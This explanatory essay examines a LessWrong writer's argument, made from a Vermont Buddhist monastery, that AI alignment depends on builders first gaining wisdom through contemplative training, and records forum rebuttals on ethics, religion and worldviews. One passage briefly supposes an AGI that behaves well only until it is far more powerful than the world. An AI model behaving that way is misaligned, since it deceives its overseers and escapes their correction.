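# Unreal's arguments linking contemplative practice and wisdom to AI alignment

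## Who Unreal is, what MAPLE is, and the argument in outline

Unreal is the username of a LessWrong writer who argues that people cannot make artificial intelligence (AI) go well while they are confused about what is good, and that meditation and monastic discipline can remove that confusion. LessWrong is an online forum for essays and debate about reasoning, decision-making and AI. The loose network of people who gathered around it is called the rationalist community, and many of them think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Unreal worked for one of the community's best-known organisations, then left and entered a Buddhist-inspired monastery in Vermont. Unreal kept writing on the forum, sometimes signing as Ren or Renshin.

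The argument concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or what is good. These can differ, because a system that does exactly what its owner intends will do harm if the owner intends harm or has misjudged what would help. Unreal's comments are about the people who hold the intentions and whether those people know what is good. Unreal says little about how engineers get a system to follow intentions.

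### From CFAR to the monastery

Unreal tells most of their history in the essay *A path out of insufficient views*, as a series of worldviews that they took up and then dropped. They grew up Christian in the United States, decided after a high-school history class that religions were human inventions, and went to Caltech to study neuroscience. They now think that science and secular humanism were a second religion, which they mistook for the absence of one. Later they held that each person should tend a "preference garden" by knowing what they want, saying so clearly, and going after it. This view failed them when they tried to help someone close to them through a severe mental crisis. He could no longer say what he wanted, and Unreal judged what he did want to be harmful and mistaken. Unreal draws no lesson about AI from the episode, but it is relevant because giving people what they say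 they want is about the simplest target anyone could set for an AI system.

In January 2015 Unreal attended a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches techniques for thinking and deciding better. Right afterwards they started a weekly group to read the Sequences, a long series of essays that the rationalist community treats as its core text. Unreal compares the group to a Bible study. A couple of years later they moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and joined CFAR as a researcher and instructor. They write that they were not very committed to CFAR's concern with AI risk and still do not know why CFAR hired them.

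Unreal's guiding idea by then was that everyone has a duty to model the world accurately, using all available information, including gut feelings. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Unreal came to believe that most of a person's motivation and decisions came from System 1, with System 2 as a useful extra. They took up work on trauma, the chakra system and Internal Family Systems (a therapy that treats the mind as a set of parts), and some people around them stopped taking them seriously. Unreal now concedes much of the criticism, acknowledging that they had let personal attachments steer their reasoning, but also thinks they were right to distrust colleagues who relied too heavily on measurement and heuristics.

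*Rest Days vs Recovery Days* (2019), one of Unreal's better-liked LessWrong posts, has the same leaning. It grew out of burnout at CFAR. On what the post calls a recovery day, a person is too depleted to do much beyond sleeping or watching television, and does not end the day refreshed. A rest day requires some energy and an empty calendar. Unreal chooses what to do on a rest day by picturing an activity, such as going to the park or sketching, and noticing how their gut responds. They add that they would not buy a house this way. Unreal also wrote for the site about circling, a group practice in which people sit together and talk about what they notice in themselves and each other at that moment.

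Unreal's faith in intuition did not last either. They write in *A path out of insufficient views* that by the end of their time at CFAR something was not working, and they left burnt out. They entered the monastery at thirty without much of a reason, beyond thinking that meditation might do something and that a monastery professing to care about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) was at least unusual. In their first speech there, Unreal berated the residents for not caring enough about modelling the world, which they now find funny. Over years of training, Unreal kept adopting and abandoning worldviews as they had before, but faster, until abandoning them became the practice.

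### The Monastic Academy

The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) is a residential training centre on about a hundred acres of rural northern Vermont. Its founder and head teacher, Soryu Forall, spent more than a decade training in monasteries across Asia. Some of the fullest description of daily life there comes from a former resident who lived at MAPLE from May 2020 to September 2023 and argues in the letter *The high control dynamics at MAPLE* that it is a cult. According to the letter, MAPLE is more than fifteen years old and had around thirty residents in 2020.

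Each month has one retreat and three "responsibility weeks". On retreat, residents keep silence and meditate for most of the day, hear a long talk from Forall in the evening, and see him alone for a short interview about their practice. In the other weeks they run MAPLE, doing the accounting, fundraising, admissions, marketing, cooking and cleaning on a common timetable that also includes chanting, meditation, exercise and study. A few residents a year go on to solitary retreats of one to three months. MAPLE's own publicity matches its critic's account of the basic schedule. An announcement from the Monastic Academy (2016) offered a residency of at least a year, with a week-long silent retreat every month and daily one-on-one interviews, for a single training fee of $6,000, with financial aid available. Residents also received room, board and a monthly stipend.

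MAPLE now offers shorter stays. When a reader of the essay mentioned thinking about monastic training, Unreal suggested a visit of about a week or a programme of one to three months. They called MAPLE "not very traditional" and recommended Asia to anyone who wanted tradition. But *Monastic Academy*, Developmental Spaces' profile of the community, reports that MAPLE's doctrine mostly follows a ten-stage model of development from the *Daśabhūmika Sūtra*, a Mahayana Buddhist text.

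*MAPLE Fundamentals*, the outline of a six-week online course from the Monastic Academy (MAPLE), traces social inequality, nuclear war, the mental health crisis and global warming to one root, the human mind. It argues that reforming broken systems will not be enough, because the mind that is "burning down the world" also runs the reformers' own lives. MAPLE says its purpose is to help people discover a new mind. The course includes twelve hours of live teaching and asks for at least thirty minutes of meditation a day.

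That list of crises does not include AI, but other descriptions emphasize it. *Buddhism, Monasteries and Existential Threats with Soryu Forall*, Simonsen's notes for a podcast interview, reports Forall's teaching that ethics begins with preventing the destruction of life on Earth. It describes the community's task as developing the wisdom, compassion and power to create AI systems that "genuinely care for all life". The aim is to build AI systems, or at least to shape those that others build, which goes well beyond training calmer engineers.

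MAPLE teaches this material in an online course called "Buddhism for AI", which Unreal has recommended to LessWrong readers. A podcast series with the same title, the Monastic Academy's *Buddhism for AI* (2025), opened on 4 January 2025 with Forall presenting an episode called "What is Artificial Intelligence?". In *You don’t save the world by doing inward-looking stuff at a monastery*, a former AI fellow at MAPLE gives an outsider's interpretation. The fellow expects people to let algorithms that seem to know them better than they know themselves make more and more of their choices, and believes MAPLE is trying to design a way of seeing the world in which truth means more than the power to predict and control. The fellow says the course is probably a more accurate guide than this interpretation.

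In the letter, the former resident attributes much larger ambitions to MAPLE, including founding the next world religion and building an artificial superintelligence that will "turn the world into a monastery". About half of the letter's quotations come from recordings or written documents and half from the writer's memory, so the exact wording should be treated with some caution. The general direction is close to what Simonsen's notes describe.

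### How far MAPLE and CFAR overlapped

Unreal, who went from CFAR to MAPLE (the Monastic Academy), was one of only two CFAR employees who had ever trained there. The other did a two-month apprenticeship a couple of years after leaving CFAR. Unreal gave these details, signing as Ren, in a comment that corrected *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a LessWrong post by the user jessicata about troubles at CFAR and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation). The post had asserted "a significant degree of overlap" between people who had worked with or at CFAR and people at MAPLE.

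MAPLE and CFAR did have looser ties. People from CFAR's wider circle sometimes visited for about a week, and some alumni of its workshops became apprentices or residents at MAPLE or another centre, Oak. Ren did not count workshop alumni as people who had worked with CFAR, because there are so many of them. Both centres had also applied for grants from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, which brought them into contact with some CFAR people. Unreal called the gap between the two worldviews "pretty large".

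The correction was only a partial defence. By Unreal's count, three former CFAR staff had turned to traditional religion, which Unreal thought might be worth a closer look. Unreal also allowed that jessicata's unease about MAPLE was "not entirely off". Still, two trainees are too few to be a movement. Unreal's argument, which CFAR never adopted, is best read as the view of one person who knows both places well.

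### The argument in four claims

Unreal makes the argument mainly in the comments under Andrew Critch's LessWrong post *Safety isn't safety without a social model* and in the essay *A path out of insufficient views*, together with the long discussion beneath it. Critch is a researcher and, according to LessWrong's *Andrew Critch* page, a co-founder of CFAR. He argues that no area of technical AI research, including alignment, is certain to help humanity, because everything depends on where the ideas end up and how people apply them. TYPE III AUDIO's narrated version, *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), gives 14 June 2024 as the date of first publication. The discussion under Unreal's essay came later, since Unreal's comment history, *All of Unreal's Comments + Replies*, lists the newest comments first and places those replies above the ones under Critch's post. Around the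 same time, Unreal was also debating with Eli Tyre and others whether religious institutions behave more ethically than secular ones.

Unreal lives at MAPLE and invites readers to visit, so these comments are partly advocacy. But Unreal gave another motive in an earlier comment, saying they had little interest in rescuing MAPLE's "shoddy reputation" on LessWrong and a lasting devotion to the rationalists, whose choices, they wrote, affect everyone.

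The outline below is a reconstruction from those scattered remarks. Unreal has not numbered the steps, and has complained more than once that readers who restate their position get it wrong.

1. Most people, alignment researchers included, are confused about what is good.
2. Technology that confused people build carries the confusion with it.
3. Contemplative training can remove the confusion.
4. Such training therefore bears on whether AI goes well.

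The first claim comes almost word for word from the thread under Critch's post, where Unreal wrote that "most modern humans are terribly confused about morality / ethics". Unreal had talked with serious mathematicians who thought they had a promising approach to alignment, and found that they were also confused about what is good. Unreal added that MAPLE exists to help answer that question.

*A path out of insufficient views* is the clearest text for the second claim. Unreal calls a person's mind compromised if they change their answers because of fear, pain or convenience. Unreal asks, "Who can build an AI from a mind that's afraid of death?" and then whether anyone expects the AI to avoid the same faults by magic. These questions are rhetorical, and the essay does not describe how a builder's fear would get into a trained system.

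The third claim uses several terms that need defining. Contemplative training is sustained practice of meditation, retreat and monastic discipline meant to change how a person sees and acts. A view, for Unreal, is any set of concepts through which someone interprets the world, and they hold that every view is insufficient, even the good ones. Training consists of letting go of views. Wisdom is what guides action once views are let go, and Unreal insists that it is neither intuition nor reasoning. Awakening is the Buddhist term for the direct insight that ends delusion. Unreal does not claim to have reached it. They write that they have not resolved the matter but that the direction is "very promising", and they report making fewer mistakes than before.

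Unreal makes a mild and a strong version of the fourth claim. In the mild version, which closes the essay, Unreal says that most people need not aim for enlightenment, but that someone who feels sick about AI and compelled to find real answers should perhaps train their mind as Unreal has. Unreal also sets an order of work in the essay, "Wisdom first. Truth first. Then build." In the discussion below the essay, Unreal makes the strong version, telling a reader that "Truly beneficial impact is only possible with Awakening" and that even stream entry, the first of the traditional stages of awakening, does not suffice. Under the mild version, meditation is one useful preparation among others for people who work on AI. If the strong version is right, nearly everyone now working on alignment, including Unreal by their own account, is unable to do the good they intend.

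Either way, the fourth claim follows from the other three only if the confusion that training removes is the same confusion that gets into the technology. A reader could accept that years of retreat make people steadier and more honest with themselves, and still doubt that those people end up knowing what an AI system should pursue.

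## Why alignment is said to depend on knowing what is good

Unreal argued for putting ethics first in reply to a post by Critch, which lists ways that successful safety research can still do harm. For example, an AI system that obeys its user will help build a dangerous system if the user asks it to. Tools that show developers how a model works also help them build the next one faster. Critch expects some readers to feel disoriented and wonder what is even good, and suggests only one remedy, a good social model, meaning a picture of how other people will use the research. Unreal took that question literally and thought somebody had to answer it.

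### From mathematics to ethics

Unreal begins with mathematics because the alignment researchers they had been talking to were mathematicians. Unreal points out that ethics does not constrain mathematics, which people can use to express wholesome and unwholesome aims equally well. A proof that a system will pursue some goal does not show whether anyone should want that goal. The mathematicians could therefore solve their chosen problem and still not know what to do with the solution. Few people on LessWrong would dispute this part of the argument.

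Unreal then applies the same reasoning to Critch's advice. A good social model is "itself a technology, and it can be used either way". Someone who can predict how governments will use a new technique might therefore withhold it, or might sell it to the one that will do the most damage.

Unreal concludes that alignment work has to start by directly answering "what is good" and how to act in accord with it. They describe this as finding the true constraints on a person's behaviour, physical and mental. They also hold that truth and goodness are entangled, and that intelligence alone has never been enough to realise this.

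The same problem may arise again, since a person might know what is good and still do something else, or use the knowledge to manipulate people who care about goodness. Unreal's wording suggests a reply, because the knowledge they have in mind includes acting on it. On this view, anyone who really saw what was good would do it. Philosophers have argued about this idea since Plato, and it is at least coherent.

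But in the same comment, Unreal also gives MAPLE the job of helping people describe the answer in mathematics. A written description lacks the protection Unreal claims for the knowledge itself. Other people can misread a formula for goodness, edit it, or feed it to a system that uses it to predict what decent people will do. Unreal's point about mathematics then applies to Unreal's own project. Even if contemplatives learn what is good, they still have to get it into a machine and keep it there, which is a large part of what alignment researchers already work on.

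It is also unclear how much the builders need to know in advance about what is good. A commenter under Critch's post described value learning as a possible exception to Critch's argument. In this approach, the AI system studies what people value and corrects its target as it learns more. If human values are mostly a matter of fact (because evolution shaped them, say), such a system might arrive at nearly the same target whoever built it. The commenter admitted that these are strong assumptions. If they held, though, confused builders could succeed, so Unreal's argument needs a reason to think they don't. Much safety work also has the more modest aim of stopping AI from killing everyone, which people can agree on without settling what a good life is.

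### The advantage over Western philosophy

A reader of the comment asked drily whether MAPLE thought it had a significant comparative advantage over all the moral philosophers of past millennia, whose efforts hadn't been enough. Unreal replied that it did, over "pretty much all of Western philosophy", and called this a bold claim. They gave no argument for it in the thread, saying it was better shown than told, and invited the reader to visit Vermont.

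A visitor could learn a fair amount about whether MAPLE's residents are kind or honest. It would be much harder to learn in a week whether they know something about goodness that Aristotle and Kant missed. To judge that, the visitor would want a moral question that MAPLE answers differently from the philosophers, and some reason to think MAPLE's answer is better, but Unreal gives no such example.

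Unreal allows that earlier attempts, in both East and West, never succeeded consistently and reliably, though they count some as significant successes. They think the present offers more leverage than usual, but rate the chances as "slim and dim". They say humanity has been losing track of what is good for millennia, and that nobody needs to work it out from scratch because "the answers have been around".

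The reader was friendlier by this point, and agreed that some valuable Eastern insights had not reached the Western mainstream and that the work was worth trying. But they disagreed about the old answers, arguing that these work less well than they once did because much of what is good depends on material circumstances, which now change faster than ever. Nobody has found a reliable way to update the answers in time, and few people acknowledge the problem.

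Unreal answered, "Hm, you know I do buy that also."

How much this concession weakens Unreal's argument depends on what changes with circumstances. Compassion might always be good even if what it requires in practice changes with factory farming or AI. Unreal could accept that with little damage to the argument. If goodness itself changes, the old answers are out of date and someone has to find new ones. Unreal did not say which of these they had accepted. They said they couldn't claim to be close to resolving the problem, and they now rested the comparative advantage on MAPLE's community of practitioners and on a training that gives young people the tools to investigate such questions for themselves. By the end of the exchange, Unreal was defending a method and a group of people more than a body of answers. This claim is more modest and more believable, but it also makes the case depend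 on whether the training works.

The reader's objection is more serious for AI than for ethics in general. Another commenter under Critch's post, responding to a proposal to align AI with human flourishing, pointed out that philosophers have never agreed on what flourishing is, and that a sufficiently powerful system might never let its definition change. They asked whether anyone would want to live permanently in the utopia of a person born three thousand years ago. People have been able to argue with old religious answers and abandon them, but a powerful system that had learned those answers might not allow it.

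Unreal thought the remaining question was whether the answers "can be taught to technology", or whether people can somehow tie technology to the good in a way that scales. Unreal did not propose a method for either.

An experiment by Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, suggests what the simplest form of the teaching might look like. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model 100 potentially harmful requests from the AILuminate safety benchmark, first as written and then with each of six sets of added instructions. The instructions drew on Buddhist ideas such as mindfulness, boundless care and emptiness (the idea that beliefs and goals have no fixed essence), and one set combined them. The average score, out of 100, rose from 59.4 with no added instructions to 74.7 with the combined set, which is a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.96). Boundless care alone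 scored 71.6. Emptiness alone, the closest of the six to Unreal's practice of dropping views, scored about 65, and the gain was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also did the grading, with 40% of the marks for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, so the researchers were partly instructing the model to write in the style that the grader rewarded. Even with better grading, the experiment would not test Unreal's claim, which is about the people who build AI, because it did not compare builders who had trained their minds with builders who hadn't. If a few lines of Buddhist advice do improve a model's behaviour, that is mild evidence against Unreal, because anyone can paste in the advice without the wisdom behind it.

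### Whether there are moral truths, and whether religions found them

Unreal assumes that there are answers when they say that the answers have been around. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. In a separate LessWrong discussion about religion, a commenter rejected moral realism and described themselves as a non-cognitivist. Non-cognitivists think it is pointless to call a sentence like "killing is wrong" true or false, usually because they think such sentences express attitudes. If they are right, two people who disagree about killing don't have a fact wrong, as at least one of them would if they disagreed about the height of a mountain. Years in a monastery might then change what a person approves of, but couldn't correct a mistake about what is good.

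Some of what Unreal says is compatible with non-cognitivism. People can still be confused about their own motives, want things that conflict, or misjudge the consequences of their actions, and training might help with any of these. But non-cognitivism undercuts the idea that trained people see goodness that untrained people miss. That idea requires some form of realism about goodness, and Unreal asserts, without argument, that truth and goodness are entangled.

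The commenter also supposed that realism was true, that people disagree about ethics because of trapped priors (beliefs so firm that new evidence no longer shifts them), and that religions free people from these priors. New religions should then show unusually high moral standards, at least before they decay into ordinary institutions. The commenter didn't think they had, and argued that either our ordinary humanitarian values are all wrong or the decay happened almost instantly.

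Unreal thought this was easy to check and offered the Buddha as a counterexample. By their account, he cared about keeping forests and rivers clean, supported an order of nuns led by women at a time when people did not believe women could become enlightened, and ordained people from the slave caste. Unreal had no specific examples ready for the environmental claim. They expected a sceptic to find places where the Buddha had treated women and men unequally, but Unreal attributed these to reasonable compromises with the society of his time. That may be fair, but it leaves little that would count against him. Unreal also said they don't personally accept humanitarian moral values and don't claim that the Buddha did. The examples therefore answer the commenter by the commenter's standards and leave open how Unreal would judge the Buddha by their own.

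Unreal called the idea that religious institutions lack moral truths "secularist propaganda". They pointed to the humanitarian aid these institutions provide and argued that they commit less violence and do less harm to the planet than secular governments such as the US government. They also noted that religious institutions did not invent nuclear weapons and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Unreal doubted that they would ever try. They also described a company, which they wouldn't name, that had offered spiritual teachers AI versions of themselves. The teachers weren't interested, and the company ended up making sales bots.

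Unreal acknowledged that religion's record includes the crusades, the jihads, hatred of gay people and the control of women's bodies, and suggested that the Black Death could explain how corruption entered the Church. A reader replied that the corruption was much older. Charlemagne had converted the Saxons by force in the late eighth century with the papacy's blessing, popes had fought kings and one another for power, and the First Crusade began in 1095, about 250 years before the plague reached Europe. The reader also thought the comparison with modern states was unfair, because religions have been losing power since the 1500s and no longer have the means to wage war as states do.

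Unreal largely accepted the point about means, writing that Catholicism "never would have collected the intelligence necessary to invent a nuke". They still thought it deserved credit, because medieval people made almost no technological progress and ran very little risk of destroying the world, whereas people today openly admit that AI could cause an extinction-level catastrophe and build it anyway. Unreal considers this worse than the crusades, because the crusaders were at least convinced that something very good would come of sending children to war.

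Eli Tyre, listed in Unreal's comment history as the author of the next reply, agrees that religions mostly don't cause existential risk, and that a contribution to existential risk can outweigh everything else a person does. But Tyre would not call an institution more ethical because it is too weak to do much harm. Tyre wants to know which people and institutions are ethical in order to learn from them and decide whom to defer to. An institution that is harmless because it is weak is little use for either, since it can't teach anyone how to use power well, and giving it power would remove what kept it harmless. Tyre compares it to a man with a bully's character who is too small to bully anyone, and to an AGI that behaves well only until it is much more powerful than the rest of the world, and so shouldn't be called aligned.

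Tyre judges an institution by what it would do under other circumstances, with more power or a different kind of power. The harm it has done is evidence but doesn't settle the matter. Tyre thinks the Catholic Church does less harm overall than OpenAI or the US government, but still wouldn't want the Church and the US government to swap positions, because the government seems to handle the stresses of power better. The two seem to Tyre about equally likely to keep their agreements and to cover up their members' crimes.

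Tyre's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. AI alignment is largely about how a system will behave once it has more power than anyone has been able to test it with, and a standard that rewards weakness doesn't help answer that. Similarly, the present harmlessness of a small monastery that hopes to shape advanced AI is little evidence of how it would behave if it succeeded.

Tyre left open one exception, for institutions that are weak because they chose to decline power. These might be safe to trust, and Tyre asked for religious examples, knowing of none in the history of the Catholic hierarchy. This is the most promising line of argument for Unreal, since renunciation is much of what monasteries are for. The spiritual teachers who turned down AI copies of themselves might count as a small example. One anecdote about an unnamed company is weak evidence, but a record of contemplatives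 refusing power they were offered would be the right kind of evidence.

A follow-up reply in the thread objected to Unreal's "we". The writer agreed that being willing to risk everyone's future for no particular ideal is awful, and probably worse than Catholicism. But the writer estimated that perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 people are willing to do it, and said that most others oppose it so far as they know about it. If that is roughly right, the danger comes less from widespread confusion about what is good than from a small group acting against what nearly everyone already believes. Moral training for that group might still help, but so might laws that restrain them, which would not depend on anyone gaining insight first.

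### Feeding people without awakening

In the discussion below *A path out of insufficient views*, a reader who thought they could start a useful company asked how Unreal thinks about having an impact. Unreal replied that truly beneficial impact requires awakening, and that until then people decide by liking and disliking, which "only creates more, bigger problems". Unreal added that people shouldn't do nothing in the meantime, and advised finding a true spiritual teacher.

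Another commenter gave the counterexample of someone who works in a soup kitchen for ten years and never meditates. That person will have an ordinary amount of delusion and may not have chosen the most effective work, but they will have helped feed hundreds or thousands of people, while someone who spent those ten years meditating will have had no impact. A person might become awakened and then do something useful, but the good would come from the useful work, which people can do without seeing clearly.

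Unreal replied that the commenter was speaking from "a materialist, consequentialist worldview", which Unreal does not accept. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on its results. Unreal wrote that this worldview had caused massive suffering and was deeply deluded about what "beneficial" means. The commenter answered that a worldview that considers letting people starve as beneficial as feeding them is itself deluded, and called the belief evil.

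Both sides overreached. Unreal never said that starving people is as good as feeding them, and ten years of meditation might well change how someone treats the people around them. But the soup kitchen counterexample stands, because it doesn't depend on consequentialism. A Christian who thinks charity is a duty would call the soup kitchen good, as would a Buddhist who thinks generosity is a virtue. To answer the counterexample, Unreal would have to explain what is missing from the good that the unawakened cook does, or which bigger problems the soup kitchen causes. Unreal objects to the commenter's philosophy but explains neither.

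The reply also makes Unreal's position harder to check. If results don't show whether an action was beneficial, then people who aren't awakened, including Unreal by their own account, have no obvious way to tell whether someone who claims to be awakened is doing good. Only other awakened people could judge, and identifying them raises the same difficulty.

In practice, Unreal still judges things by their results. They object to consequentialism because it has caused suffering, which is an objection to its consequences. Their defence of the medieval Church also relied on results, since it credited the Church with not bringing the world close to extinction. So the two sides share a test, which Unreal uses whenever it favours them, and the soup kitchen does well by that test.

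Unreal could have drawn a better reply from their own essay, where they write that because AI could ruin the planet and destroy all life, the right answer "has to be RIGHT every single time". Other people can correct a confused cook's small mistakes, but a confused builder of very powerful AI might make one that nobody can correct. This would explain why the standard should be higher for AI than for cooking. It would also mean replacing the general claim that truly beneficial impact requires awakening with a narrower one about work where a single error could be fatal. Even the narrower claim is debatable, because people who run dangerous technology usually assume that everyone makes mistakes, and they rely on independent checks and reversible steps rather than on an operator who is never wrong.

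Another reader disagreed with Unreal's essay if it meant that people should work on enlightenment before working on the existential risk from AGI, because "We may well not have the time." A reply pointed out that a shortage of time does not change what success requires. People have named many different things that someone must figure out before efforts to prevent catastrophe can succeed, and it would be worth knowing whether any of these claims is true, even if there is too little time to act on it.

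That reply is logically sound, but it applies equally to every candidate for what is missing, and Unreal would still have to show that awakening is the right one. If they could, and time really were short, training the builders would be an odd remedy, since few of them would finish in time. The natural conclusion would be to stop building. Unreal comes close to this in the argument about religion, where they complain that people in the modern world are so identified with science and technology that "we aren't willing to stop".

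## Wisdom and clear seeing as action without a worldview

Unreal's case for awakening depends on the claim that people can act well without consulting any worldview, and that they act better this way. Unreal makes this claim in *A path out of insufficient views* and refines it in the comments. They use "worldview" loosely, for a person's beliefs, their aliefs (gut-level attitudes that may contradict those beliefs) and whatever procedure the person uses to decide things. The term therefore covers Christianity, utilitarianism and a spreadsheet for choosing between jobs.

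### From failed worldviews to "Discard Ignorance"

Unreal first argues that false worldviews spread because worldviews compete for followers, and those that best get people to cooperate and pool their resources win. Christians who agree about the Trinity, or about whether faith is enough for salvation, can form a church and send out missionaries whether or not the doctrine is true. Unreal thinks success at coordinating people might even be a sign that a worldview is less true. That seems too strong for science, which Unreal counts among worldviews, because a bridge designed with false mechanics can fall down even if everyone believes the mechanics. As one commenter pointed out, beliefs also differ in how well they predict what people observe, which is separate from how popular they are.

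Unreal then goes through the worldviews they have held and dropped. They gave up Christianity because the major religions overlapped and none seemed to have a special claim to universal truth. After secular humanism and the "preference garden", they tried to model the world accurately. They gave this up because they noticed that people expect to find truth through the way of thinking they identify with, whether System 2 reasoning or System 1 feeling, but identifying with it doesn't make its answers true. Unreal rejects Internal Family Systems and the chakras with "Nope" and gives no further reason.

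The early changes came at about ages 4 or 5, 14, 21, 25 and 27, and sped up only with monastic training. Unreal warns that someone who tries this without a teacher "could go nuts".

Unreal concludes from this history that no worldview will ever give the best answer in every circumstance, and that more computing power wouldn't help. Unreal's remedy is to discard every fixed point, including priors and posteriors (what a person believes before and after seeing some evidence), map and territory, past and future, the sense of being a self, and all concepts. Unreal writes, "All of these things are Ignorance. Discard Ignorance." Unreal predicted that readers probably wouldn't understand this, and one replied that many of the items looked distinctly like knowledge.

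In *All of plex's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong user plex asked whether "discard" meant loosening one's grip on a concept so that one's thinking can move, or trying to get rid of the concept itself. Unreal answered that loosening is a good start, and that the person should then let go of the concept too. Unreal compared concepts to a video of a waterfall. Someone standing in front of the waterfall doesn't need the video, or even the concept "waterfall", which "actually gets in the way". Unreal described the letting go as gentle, like unclenching a hand.

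Unreal says it is fine for most people to keep a worldview that works for them, and that models have their uses. But they also say models "cannot hold the truth anywhere in them", so they want wisdom to come before models.

### Whether an imperfect view is worse than none

One commenter thought the search for a perfect worldview sounded like "a skill issue", because people often choose their concepts before studying their subject and then blame the subject for being complicated. Someone who insists on representing a neural network as a decision tree will need an absurdly large tree, which only shows that a tree was a poor choice. The commenter advised doing the work of finding concepts that fit.

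Another commenter replied that some things are complicated whatever concepts people use. They doubted that anyone would ever losslessly compress enwik9, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, to less than 8% of its size. They also regretted that the best way to tell whether a subject is complicated or people just lack skill is to have many people spend years on different approaches. In a further reply, a commenter argued that people will never have answers to all their questions about themselves and each other, because they are part of what they are asking about and keep remaking themselves.

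These replies support a modest version of Unreal's claim, that every model leaves something out, which few people on LessWrong would deny. But Unreal needs the much stronger claim that a person does better with no model at all. That doesn't follow, because an incomplete model is still better than none for most purposes.

In place of a worldview, Unreal appeals to direct contact with reality. They would accept talk of "discovering" the right concepts if it meant dropping all fixed priors, meeting reality without any concepts, having a deep insight, and only then building whatever set of concepts was most useful. Even that set would eventually fail. A reader objected that this sounded like a metaphysical claim to unmediated access to reality, the kind of claim the Buddha seems to have avoided. Unreal didn't know how else to phrase it, but said they wanted to stay consistent with dependent origination,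 the Buddhist teaching that everything arises in dependence on other things.

Seeing without concepts is difficult. If everything depends on conditions, so does seeing, and a person looking at a waterfall has eyes and a brain that have already sorted the scene into water, rock and distance. They can drop the word "waterfall" and still see the scene sorted that way. The comparison shows that people can do without some concepts some of the time, but Unreal's argument requires more than that.

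A reader also asked how Unreal knew that all worldviews fail, and whether readers could work it out for themselves. Unreal said only awakened readers could. Unreal's own confidence came from practice, insight and teachings from "someone who knows". They added that to understand the claim, a person must have found at least a partial solution as well as watched their worldviews fail. The life story in the essay therefore illustrates the claim but doesn't establish it, and a reader who hasn't trained has to rely on testimony.

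### Intelligence, wisdom and pressure

Unreal contrasts intelligence with the wisdom that is supposed to replace worldviews. A reader who was also meditating defended the mind as a useful instrument for gathering information. Unreal agreed that they use their own mind and wouldn't choose to be less smart, but thought people were overusing theirs. "Intelligence doesn't solve problems. It creates problems", they wrote, whereas "Wisdom resolves problems."

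Taken literally, this is false. People used intelligence to work out how to prevent smallpox, and those whose lives were saved didn't need to be wise. In their remarks on religion, Unreal argues that intelligence is deeply involved in the destruction of life on the planet. This suggests they meant that intelligence gives people more power without improving what they do with it, so that each solution makes a new kind of harm possible. That is a reasonable worry about AI, and many alignment researchers share it. But it doesn't show that wisdom would be enough on its own, since someone who wisely wants to stop an epidemic still has to find out how the disease spreads.

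Ben Pace, of the LessWrong team, argued that ethical people need a considered and dependable perspective, because someone whose views keep changing can't hold to a principle when stronger forces push against it. Unreal agreed, and urged people to make their views as ethical and truthful as they could. But Unreal thought that even robust principles can "go out the window" when a person is in great pain or about to die, and that the path out of views was more reliable still.

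People do abandon their principles under threat, but it is less clear that the principles are to blame. If a witness believes that lying is wrong and lies because someone threatened their family, the belief was right and fear stopped the witness from acting on it. The natural remedy is to train people to act well when they are afraid. Unreal would reply that fear and hope come partly from clinging to a fixed position, so dropping the position weakens them. That may be true of some fears, such as a researcher's fear of being wrong about a favourite theory, but it fits badly with the people who hold out longest. Unreal says those who stay principled in extreme circumstances are "worth looking into", and many of the obvious examples are religious martyrs, who died for very fixed views.

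### Pace's attempts to restate the claim

Pace first took Unreal to mean that they now relied much less on explicit theory. He recognised this in himself, and was surprised by how little thought he had given to some large or frightening decisions. He also knew people he respected who reasoned explicitly about whether to take a snack break, and thought they would be stronger if they trusted System 1 more. But he didn't think anyone could stay principled without a lot of deliberate reflection on confusing decisions. If he had to bet, he would bet on someone who depends on explicit theory becoming more principled than someone kind and intuitive who sees little point in arguing about principles.

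Unreal said this missed the point. System 1 and System 2 were both unreliable. The wisdom that guided them could make skilful use of both, but it was not based in either one or in "any 'process' whatsoever". It wasn't intelligence, intuition, instinct or thinking about one's own thinking, and more intelligence or intuition didn't improve it. Unreal asked whether anyone could repeat this back without adding or subtracting anything.

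Another commenter suggested that the goal was to judge which kind of thinking each situation calls for, and to combine System 1 and System 2 fluidly. Unreal appreciated the attempt but rejected the suggestion. It describes a skill that people can improve by getting better at reasoning or noticing, which conflicts with what Unreal had just said.

Pace tried again, this time trying to pass an ideological Turing test, which means stating someone's position so well that they would accept it as their own. He said that people learn by first doing what feels natural, then following rigid rules, and finally letting go of the rules and doing what comes naturally again, only better. Some people get stuck on the rules and can't play music without a metronome, or have to sleep on every purchase over $1,000. Pace asked for a score from 1 to 10. Unreal gave the account of learning a 3 and the paragraphs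 about people trapped by rules a 2, calling them mostly irrelevant.

The reason for the 3 is that good action becomes natural through practice in Pace's version, whereas Unreal thinks it was natural all along and practice removes whatever was in the way. They had compared this to a tennis player who drills a stroke that feels awkward, then one day realises that the body had wanted to move this way from the start and that the old stroke was cramped. Unreal says the mind likewise naturally wishes to be good, caring, brave and steady once training has removed the obstacles. They think there is something "more natural than biology" and no bottom layer to find, so by "natural" they don't mean biological. They compare a person to a banana tree and say that anything someone can peel away was never the truth of that person, who should discard it and keep going.

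A commenter on the essay shared two Zen verses that draw a similar contrast. In the first, the mind is a bright mirror that people must keep polishing. In the second, by Huineng, there is no mirror and so nowhere for dust to settle. Unreal's stated view is closer to Huineng's, although years of monastic training seem much like the polishing in the first verse.

Pace's third version was much closer to Unreal's view. He suggested that as people become better they feel less friction, and that they improve by dropping unhealthy habits rather than learning a new way to be. In his own experience, though, he had mostly become a better person by finding good principles and relying on them. He also couldn't tell what state Unreal thought people were approaching, because Unreal kept saying what it wasn't. People might be born in the right state and then pick up bad habits, or they might never have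 been in it and have to reach it by practice.

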